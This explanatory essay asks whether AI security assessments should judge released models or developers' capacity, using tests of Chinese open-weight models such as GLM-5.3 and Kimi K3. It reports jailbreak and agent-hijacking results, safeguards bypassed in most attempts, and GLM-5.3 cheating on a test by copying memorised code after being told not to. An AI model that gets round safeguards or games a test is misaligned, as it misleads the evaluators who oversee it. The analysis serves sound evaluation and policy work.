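# Should AI risk assessments target a released model or the developer's capacity to build the next one?

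## What is the difference between assessing a model and assessing its developer?

Governments have begun to assess AI systems as possible threats to national security, as they have long assessed foreign armies and terrorist groups. Such an assessment can be about a model that testers can already run, or about the organisation that built it and what that organisation could build next. Public debate often conflates the two. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a capable model that anyone can download, and people in Washington argued over how to respond. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in August, calls for quick public tests of Chinese models and for cutting off their developers' access to advanced chips. Tests of Kimi K3 show what the model can do, but much less about how soon Moonshot could finish a better one or how much longer it would need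 with fewer chips.

### What a model is, and what it takes to build one

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. It learns from data rather than following rules that programmers wrote by hand. What it has learned is stored in its weights, or parameters, which are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next.

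The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer makes a model. The developer first gathers and cleans an enormous amount of text, images and other material. In pre-training, it uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to adjust the model's weights over weeks or months. Post-training, which takes less computation and more human labour, adapts the model to particular kinds of work. The developer then combines the model with other software to make a system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts.

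All this takes compute, staff, methods, data and money. Compute is the amount of calculation, which engineers often count in floating-point operations (FLOP), roughly single additions or multiplications. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. These inputs can partly replace one another. Better methods reach the same capability with less compute (algorithmic progress), and their report cites projections that training will become two to six times more efficient every year. At three times a year, a training run that needs 9,000 chips today would need 1,000 in two years.

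Distillation is a cheaper route, in which the developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, "teacher" model. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Because the teacher must already exist, distillation helps a laboratory catch up with the leaders but does not by itself put it ahead of them.

Developer capacity is what a developer could build within a stated time, given its compute, staff, methods, data and money. The term means little without a stated time, because a firm that cannot build a given model this year may be able to build it easily within three years.

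A released model is one that people outside the developer can use or download. Many companies keep the weights, the model's parameters, on their own servers and let customers send in requests, so they can watch for abuse, close an account, repair a filter or withdraw the model. A company that publishes an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights and gives up these controls. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who saved the files can keep running them or post them elsewhere. The model's training to refuse harmful requests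 also offers little protection after release, since further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it.

### Capability, intent and opportunity

Intelligence analysts had a standard way of taking a threat apart long before AI. Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking Threat*, traces its best-known published form to the political scientist J. David Singer, who in 1958 wrote it as a multiplication:

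$$\text{threat perception} = \text{estimated capability} \times \text{estimated intent}$$

The formula multiplies capability by intent, so, as the intelligence scholar Richard Betts put it, "if either one is zero, the threat is zero". Many practitioners now add opportunity as a third factor. Canada's Integrated Threat Assessment Centre, for instance, combines reports of intent and capability with opportunity and timing to determine the country's terrorism threat level.

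Vandepeer does not think that analysts actually multiply numbers, and he considers the two-factor model too simple for non-state groups, which are harder to identify and count than armies. His objection also applies to open-weight models, where the actor could be anyone able to download the model and run it on their own hardware.

In this scheme, capability belongs to an actor, and a model supplies only part of it. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists six things that vary between attackers: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, operational infrastructure, money, and how long they can keep at it. Zhang complains that developers who test models for misuse routinely leave their assumptions about these implicit. Testers also have to supply the other two factors, intent and opportunity. *Preliminary Assessment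 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks "when directed to do so and given initial network access". The direction stands in for intent and the access for opportunity. That is a reasonable way to run a test, but the result covers only the model's part of capability.

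Assessments of models and of developers both measure capability, so even a perfect estimate of what a developer can build leaves open who would use it and for what. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI by the Washington think tank CNAS, separates two routes by which harm could reach the United States. In the first, the Chinese state uses the systems itself, and analysts can study its intentions. In the second, the systems spread around the world, and the person who misuses one may have no connection with China.

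### Four kinds of claim

Suppose that a laboratory called Alder has published an open-weight model, Alder-1. Testers have a simulated attack on a company network, and a model passes if it completes the attack in at least half of its attempts. Write $C=1$ if Alder has built a model that passes by the end of 2028, and $C=0$ if it has not. Write $X=1$ if Alder obtains 50,000 more advanced chips during 2027, and $X=0$ if it does not. People who call Alder a threat might mean any of these:

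| Kind of claim | Example | Notation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding about a released model | "With these tools, Alder-1 completes the attack about 30% of the time." | $P(\text{success} \mid \text{Alder-1, tools}) \approx 0.3$ |
| Forecast | "Alder will probably have a model that passes by the end of 2028." | $P(C=1 \mid E)$, where $E$ is today's evidence |
| Conditional statement | "If Alder gets the chips, it will probably have one." | $P(C=1 \mid X=1)$ or $P(C=1 \mid do(X=1))$ |
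| Counterfactual statement | "Alder got the chips and succeeded. Without them it would have failed." | $P(C_{X=0}=0 \mid X=1, C=1)$ |

More runs of the test would improve the finding. If the 30% comes from three successes in ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 7% and 65%, and a hundred attempts would narrow that range a good deal. Better elicitation, in which testers use prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do, would also improve the finding, but information about Alder's finances would not. For open weights, Tse and colleagues want the assessment to cover whatever a well-resourced downloader could extract by further training, which may be well above what the model does on the day of release.

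Alder-1's test score is highly relevant to the forecast, but it is one of many items in $E$, along with Alder's chips, its hiring, the pace of algorithmic progress and Alder's past capability lag (how long after the leading models it has usually reached a given level). Once the forecast date passes, anyone can check the forecast, provided that the forecaster fixed a resolution criterion in advance (a rule for deciding whether the forecast came true). "Half of its attempts by the end of 2028" is a complete or nearly complete criterion.

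The conditional statement has two entries in the table because the English sentence is ambiguous. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), separates seeing from doing. $P(C=1 \mid X=1)$ is the chance of success for a laboratory that an analyst *sees* obtaining chips. $P(C=1 \mid do(X=1))$ is the chance if somebody steps in and *makes* it have them. To see how far apart these can be, suppose there is an even chance that Alder has its government's backing. With backing it gets the chips with probability 0.8, and without backing with probability 0.2. Its chances of success are:

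| | Chips | No chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backing | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| No backing | 0.3 | 0.1 |

An analyst who sees the chips arrive should now put the chance of backing at 80%, which makes the chance of success 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. For a laboratory seen without chips, it is 0.18. But a foreign government that blocks the shipment does not change whether Alder has backing, so the chance of backing stays at 50%. The chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50 if chips are supplied from outside and 0.30 if they are withheld. The chips themselves therefore raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points. The 44-point gap in the first comparison overstates their effect because it also reflects the difference in the chance of backing.

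Evidence for the "doing" version must come from experiments or a causal model. No one will randomly assign chips to AI laboratories, so analysts look for cases in which chip supply changed for reasons unrelated to the laboratory.

The counterfactual statement is harder still. Suppose it is 2029, and Alder got the chips and succeeded. Would it have succeeded without them? Even if the figures above are exactly right, they allow any probability from 26% to 68%, because nobody observes the same laboratory both with and without the chips. The figures therefore don't show how often a laboratory that succeeds with the chips would also succeed without them. If we assume that extra chips never turn a success into a failure, the probability is 68%. (Alder gets the chips and succeeds with probability 0.31; it gets them and would have succeeded regardless with probability 0.21; and 0.21/0.31 is 0.68.)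 Under that assumption, the claim in the table that Alder would have failed without the chips has a probability of only 32%, even though success was more than three times as common among laboratories observed with chips.

That added assumption is about how chips affect research, and no count of laboratories and outcomes could establish it. More generally, *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes each step, from association to intervention to counterfactual, as needing strictly stronger assumptions or data. Marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what is already possible with other models and tools, is hard to assess for the same reason once the model is out, since it requires a comparison with a world without the model, which nobody can observe.

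### How the two assessments come apart

Alder-1, at 30%, fails the test. Suppose that Alder deliberately made it small so it could run on phones, and that the company owns 100,000 advanced chips and is halfway through training a much larger model. The forecast of what Alder can build next is then not reassuring, despite the reassuring finding about Alder-1.

The stronger model may already exist. Tse and colleagues recount that Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model before it published the weights, so for a while the company had a model that the public could not download. Some dangers involve no release at all. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of a developer that guards a powerful training method badly, so that a foreign adversary steals it and builds its own models. For such reasons, they argue for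 entity-based regulation, meaning rules triggered by features of a company, such as its research spending, rather than features of one of its products.

In a second version of the example, Alder has twenty employees and a one-month lease on its chips. It distils Alder-1 from a much stronger foreign model, and this time Alder-1 passes. Soon after publication, the stronger model's owner blocks Alder's access, the lease runs out and the staff leave. Alder's capacity to build another model is now close to nothing, but Alder-1 is exactly as dangerous as before. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might exploit a frontier open-weight model into four tiers, from ordinary users who change nothing to actors with resources like a developer's own. None of these people needs Alder to stay in business. People in one tier can also help those in another. For example, a professional team can strip out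 the safeguards and post the altered version for ordinary users to run.

Distillation weakens the inference that Alder could build a model at least as capable as the one it released, because part of the capability the test measured came from the teacher model.

### The decisions at stake

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to identify the decision their results will inform before choosing the threat, the capability and the threshold. Four decisions come up often. Developers decide whether to release a model, and whether to publish its weights or only sell access. Government agencies and private firms decide which models to buy, host or build into their products. Exporting governments decide who may have advanced chips. The United States does this partly through the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.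 The list includes the Chinese developer Zhipu.

The last decision is how much to prepare defenses, and how fast. Governments must make it, as must the operators of hospitals, power grids and company networks that an attacker might target. UK AISI, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), warned that cyber defenders have "a short window to prepare" before the abilities of today's leading models may become available without the same safeguards.

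## What can testing a released model establish?

A test can prove that a model is able to do something, because the testers can watch the model do it. Proving that a model is unable to do something is much harder, because a failure may come from the tools, the settings or the number of attempts, and somebody else may later do better with the same weights. This matters most for open-weight models, because people outside the test can keep trying for years.

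### The tests of Chinese models, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It tested them and four American models on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the best American model scored higher than DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

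CAISI also tested the models' security. It gave agents (models that act on their own using tools such as email) malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on the leading American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

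Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American models. The gap depended on the subject. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on problems from a Stanford mathematics contest for high-school students, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

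Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed its overall ability near that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber ability near that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommends.

Much of the cyber evidence comes from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must write the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. Software then runs the exploit and checks for 16 possible achievements, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program up to arbitrary code execution, which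 lets an attacker make the program run anything. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available achievements. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had been released only to selected users, earned 57.2%.

UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2, and its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model did about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. In "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 did only as well as the older Opus 4.5. UK AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls halfway lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has trouble sustaining a long plan.

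Kimi K3 followed within weeks. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and reported their results before Moonshot had published the weights. In their tests, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

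It also finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. This shows that it can, but one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The two best models finished six and seven times out of ten, so they are probably more reliable, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model and reported a score of about 9.8 out of 16 (61%) on ExploitBench. Twelve days later, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview, is strongly capable of building complete exploits by itself. They also used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, and report that the same methods never worked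 against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it gains if customers and governments come to see open Chinese models as dangerous. This calls for caution mainly about the comparison of safeguards, where Anthropic's own product comes out best. The capability result is better supported, because CAISI's figures are consistent with it, as are the tests by a security company and the Japanese government described below.

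### How CAISI merges many tasks into one score

To say that GLM-5.2 is "similar to" GPT-5.2, CAISI has to combine results from very different benchmarks. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. In CAISI's version, model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, and the model's chance of solving the task is

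$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, a model's chance of success is 50%. CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The overall score used results from 35 models and 15 benchmarks, and CAISI fits cyber ability separately.

On CAISI's charts, a gain of $D$ points multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by $10^{D/400}$, so a gain of 400 points multiplies them by ten. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving some task. Its odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. A model 400 points higher has odds of 2.5, or a 71% chance (2.5/3.5). A model 200 points higher than the first has odds of about 0.79, or a 44% chance.

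The same 400-point gap makes much less difference to success rates on an easy task. If the weaker model succeeds 90% of the time, its odds of success are 9 to 1. The stronger model's odds are then 90 to 1, a success rate of about 99%. Easy benchmarks can therefore make models look equal. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%, but they were 36 percentage points apart on ExploitBench.

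A single score also requires assuming that models differ in only one way. Under the formula, a model with higher ability has a better chance on every task. But GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive, a collection of hacking puzzles (70.5% to 65.6%), and lower on ExploitBench (40.7% to 57.2%). Someone who defends browsers should care more about ExploitBench than about any merged score. Kimi K3's cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, so UK AISI and CAISI gave it a wider margin of error.

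### Why a low score proves little

The clearest example of weak elicitation comes from Japan's AI Safety Institute. It ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 and got an average of 0.61 points out of 16, well below the 2.80 it had measured for the older GLM-5.2. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) that the institute checked the logs and found the model had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. The model may have written good exploits on those tasks without submitting them for grading.

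The institute then changed three settings in the harness, the software that passes tasks and tool results to the model. The settings governed whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning and whether the harness explicitly switched on its reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's new average was 8.34, more than twice GLM-5.2's score and higher than the 5.22 scored by Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The institute could not determine which of the three changes had mattered.

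The published ExploitBench results for the two models are below, as percentages of the maximum score. Z.ai describes its scoring in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, and 日本時事新聞 reports the company's score for GLM-5.3 as about 8.70 out of 16 points.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Scoring of GLM-5.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai | – | about 54% | Everything achieved across three rounds |
| CAISI | 21.4% | about 61% | Best of three attempts |
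| Japan's AI Safety Institute, first run | 17.5% | 3.8% | One attempt |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, corrected | 21.0% | 52.1% | One attempt |

Without the other rows, 3.8% would have looked like a finding. CAISI guards against this kind of error by reproducing some of the developer's published scores before it trusts its own set-up, as it did for GLM-5.2 on two benchmarks. Differences in set-up can still have smaller effects. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5-10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. On ExploitBench, CAISI's July report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, while the joint report on Kimi K3 gave it 24%. The July score's standard error of 0.9 points accounts only for chance variation.

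The number of attempts matters too. If a model has a 40% chance of building an exploit in one attempt, and attempts are independent, it has a 78% chance of building one at least once in three attempts. An attacker who needs to succeed only once will usually care about the higher figure.

Most testers stop well short of what a determined attacker might try. UK AISI writes that it probably underestimated open models slightly, because it did no special work to improve their performance. The gains from further training can be far larger. GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 through further training, including practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments. CAISI finished a competent assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, and five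 weeks later, on August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. Z.ai had its own staff, data and chips for this, and most people who download a model could not match it. Still, GLM-5.2's score clearly did not show the most its base model could do, so a score is better read as a minimum.

The same goes for tests of safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals. Its refusals offer limited protection because anyone who hosts the model can remove them. CAISI therefore treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

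Safeguards also complicate the comparison with American models. To measure the most that the models could do, CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as the filters that block dangerous requests, which members of the public can't do. When UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the leading models, they were therefore comparing what the models can do, rather than what the public can get them to do. Comparing what the public can get them to do would make Kimi K3 look worse for security than its rank suggests, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

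### Why a high score can mislead

A model may do well on a test because it has already seen the answers. The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find vulnerabilities that testers had deliberately put into open-source code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this does not work for flaws that were already in the original. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even after Irregular told it not to. Cutting off internet access does not solve this, because the code is already in the weights. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models.

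Private benchmarks are a partial remedy. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but on CAISI's own unpublished software benchmark, it scored significantly below even the older Opus 4.6.

ExploitBench also has the memory problem, because its vulnerabilities and their fixes are public. Japan's institute warns that its results do not show whether GLM-5.3 worked out the exploits or drew on something from its training, and that they do not measure the ability to find unknown flaws. The institute also tested V8 on its own. In a real browser, an attacker who takes control of V8 must still escape a sandbox, a barrier meant to protect the rest of the computer.

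The simulated networks are easier than real ones in other ways. "The Last Ones" has no defenders watching for intruders and no defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Its designers also made sure that a path to the goal exists. Real networks may not have one, although many are old and badly maintained.

Judging by the results, Irregular's own attack scenarios are harder. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

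These errors make scores too high, while weak elicitation makes them too low, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel. The same score can understate what the model could do with better tools and overstate what it would do to a well-run bank.

### Models and results that nobody outside can see

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before it released the weights. The company attributed the delay to the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It wanted time to test and strengthen its controls while its security partners tried the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in the newsletter The Batch, contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of such attacks.

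The delay gave the partners a chance to find and repair flaws before everyone else had the model. It also shows how tests of released models lag behind the releases. CAISI published its GLM-5.3 assessment on September 17, about three weeks after the weights came out. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI (2026) published its findings a month later, on July 17. By then no finding could have led anyone to recall the model. Kimi K3 was an exception because Moonshot let people use it for some days before publishing the weights, and the two institutes reported during that time.

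Before the announcement, outsiders could only guess that a model like GLM-5.3 existed. Z.ai must have had a version of it for some time, since the company had run the benchmarks. A government that judged Z.ai by its released models in early August would have based its judgment on GLM-5.2.

A model can also be public while its developer is unknown. The Batch describes an anonymous model, "Ox Alpha", that became popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Z.ai later confirmed that it was a smaller version of GLM-5.3. Before then, anyone could have tested Ox Alpha, but they could not have drawn any certain conclusions about Z.ai from the results.

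Published test results can also be incomplete. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. The GLM-5.2 report has no such measurement. In August, Representative Ro Khanna complained to the Commerce Secretary that CAISI had stopped publishing this work, and asked about press reports that it had been blocked from publishing some assessments (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). If the press reports are right, the lack of a published warning about a model is weak evidence that the model is harmless.

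### From a score to a conclusion about national security

Tests are most directly relevant to deciding whether to use the tested model. If an agency is considering letting DeepSeek's R1-0528 read and answer its email, CAISI's result on malicious instructions is a good reason not to. This conclusion assumes only that the agency's set-up would be roughly like CAISI's.

When the Commerce Department announced the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI had tested three models from one company. Ten months later, it tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, another Chinese developer's model, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 was still easier to hijack than American closed models when CAISI's software searched for attacks suited to each model. The tests showed that DeepSeek's models were extremely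 weak, but generalising that finding to Chinese AI required evidence from other developers.

A verified exploit is also a sound basis for warning defenders. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits that achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 tasks, with one attempt at each. The test cost an estimated $679 in usage fees, or about $17 a task. A government can conclude from this that the ability is now cheap and that nobody can withdraw it. To conclude that attacks will *increase*, it must assume that people with bad intentions will use the model, that they can set it up properly (which a national institute failed to do at first), and that they did not already have tools as good. It must also make an assumption about how well likely targets are defended.

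Reassuring conclusions need more support than alarming ones, and they go out of date sooner. On July 23, the official finding on Kimi K3, by then the strongest open-weight model in the institutes' cyber tests, was that it could not achieve arbitrary code execution on any task. Three weeks later, Z.ai announced a model that could. The finding about Kimi K3 was correct, and would have misled only someone who took it as a finding about Chinese developers or about how long defenders had left.

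Finding that a model is "behind" the American leaders is even less reassuring on its own. A hospital wants to know whether a model can break into its network, and a better model elsewhere doesn't change the answer. The ranking matters more for judging competition between countries, but that comparison should also include what each side has not released.

Forecasts need the most additional evidence. UK AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether later open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A series of test scores can suggest a trend, but whether it continues depends mostly on the developer. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report includes a few relevant facts about Z.ai, which listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, took in $105 million of revenue in 2025 and planned a second listing in Shanghai to raise more capital. These facts appear in a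 short background section and do not affect the scores. The report does not estimate how many chips the money could buy, or what Z.ai could build with them.

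## How can a developer's future capacity be estimated?

Z.ai took in $105 million during 2025, enough to rent about 6,000 advanced chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour, the rate its competitor DeepSeek used to price one of its own training runs. This is a crude estimate of what Z.ai can build because it ignores the money the company raised from investors, its other expenses, and how good its researchers are. A better estimate covers compute, staff, methods, money and data, but outsiders can measure only some of these well.

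### Compute

Analysts usually start with chips, because chips leave records such as sales figures, customs declarations and court cases. They convert different chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. The rule in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is to divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. This works better for training than for serving customers. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, has only 15% of the H100's peak speed, but it reads its memory slightly faster, and reading memory is often the bottleneck when a model generates answers.

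A chip count then has to become an amount of training:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}$$

An H100 chip can do about $10^{15}$ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If 10,000 of them run for 90 days at 40% of that speed, they perform about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A developer with half the chips can do the same training in twice the time, so a chip shortage more often delays a model of a given size than prevents it.

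*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, is the most detailed public work on chips smuggled into China. It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate draws on two methods. The first adds up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then corrects for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each one sells, which gives a median of 700,000.

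That agreement is mildly reassuring, though some of the same cases appear on both sides. The biggest unknown is what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess of 25% is based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range runs from 10% to 80%. Official records also contain traces of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify universities and research institutions that had probably acquired restricted Nvidia chips directly. The US government may not know the total either. The enforcement budget of the agency responsible for the chip rules has shrunk in real terms while its duties have grown (CNAS,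 2025).

Epoch AI's comparisons imply that China also had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Adding the smuggled chips brings the total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million, of which a fifth to more than half were smuggled.

China's own factories add relatively little AI compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. That forecast could be badly wrong if Chinese memory makers improve quickly. Legal imports could change the total faster. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that a US rule from January 2026 could allow exports of up to a million chips. The H200, the best chip Nvidia may sell under the rule, has the same peak speed as the H100, so a million would increase China's stock by roughly half.

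Rented chips are the hardest to count. A Chinese company that rents a data centre in Malaysia imports no chips, and US rules generally allow such rentals. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from about 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025, subtracts those that cloud companies don't own or that American laboratories have reserved, and finds about 9 million available to rent. This is an upper limit on Chinese use, but if Chinese customers rented just 5% of it, they would have another 450,000 H100-equivalents.

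One could also estimate how many chips China has from how much AI people there use. A second ChinaTalk analysis does this, and its result depends heavily on the share of those chips working at any given moment. The analyst uses 20%, within a range of 10% to 30%. Using 10% instead would double the estimated number of chips.

These figures are all for a whole country, but an assessment of Moonshot or Z.ai needs the company's share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives estimates of compute use by individual developers, but only for five of the largest. For most Chinese laboratories, analysts have to guess compute from funding, hiring, the size of published models and occasional remarks by executives.

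### Staff, money and data

The best-known public study of a Chinese laboratory's staff is by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), they traced the careers of the people who wrote five DeepSeek papers. Of the roughly 200 authors whose careers they could follow, more than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China.

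This is good evidence that DeepSeek doesn't depend on foreign training for its staff, so tighter visa rules would do little to stop it. It is weaker evidence of what DeepSeek can build, because author lists count a principal designer and a summer intern equally, leave out people whose work the company keeps secret, and go out of date when a competitor hires someone away.

Staff numbers are also a weaker guide to a developer's capacity now that AI systems do some of the research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) interprets recent evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as showing that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of research. If that holds for other developers, a small company with good AI agents and enough chips to run them could do the work of a much larger one.

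Revenue is easier to find, at least for companies that sell shares to the public. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But revenue is a poor guide to what a developer can spend, because a parent company, investors or a government may fund it. A hedge fund financed DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

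Data is the input outsiders know least about. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it checked came with a full recipe for its training data. Developers sometimes disclose the quantity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that data per active parameter (the parameters a model uses for each piece of text) has grown 3.1-fold a year in open-weight models since 2022. But quantity matters less than it used to, because much of the recent improvement comes from practice problems with checkable answers and from the outputs of other models, and companies rarely describe either in enough detail for outsiders to count them.

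### Algorithmic progress

Customs records don't capture improvements in methods, so researchers infer them from results. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper from Epoch AI and academic colleagues, compared language models from different years and estimated how much compute each would have needed to predict text equally well. The requirement halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year, and three times a year is still a common round figure. But halving times from 2 to 22 months fitted the data, so the annual gain could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 64 times.

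The pace may have changed since. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This timing suggests that better methods caused the speedup, but the scores also reflect extra compute, and the index cannot separate the two.

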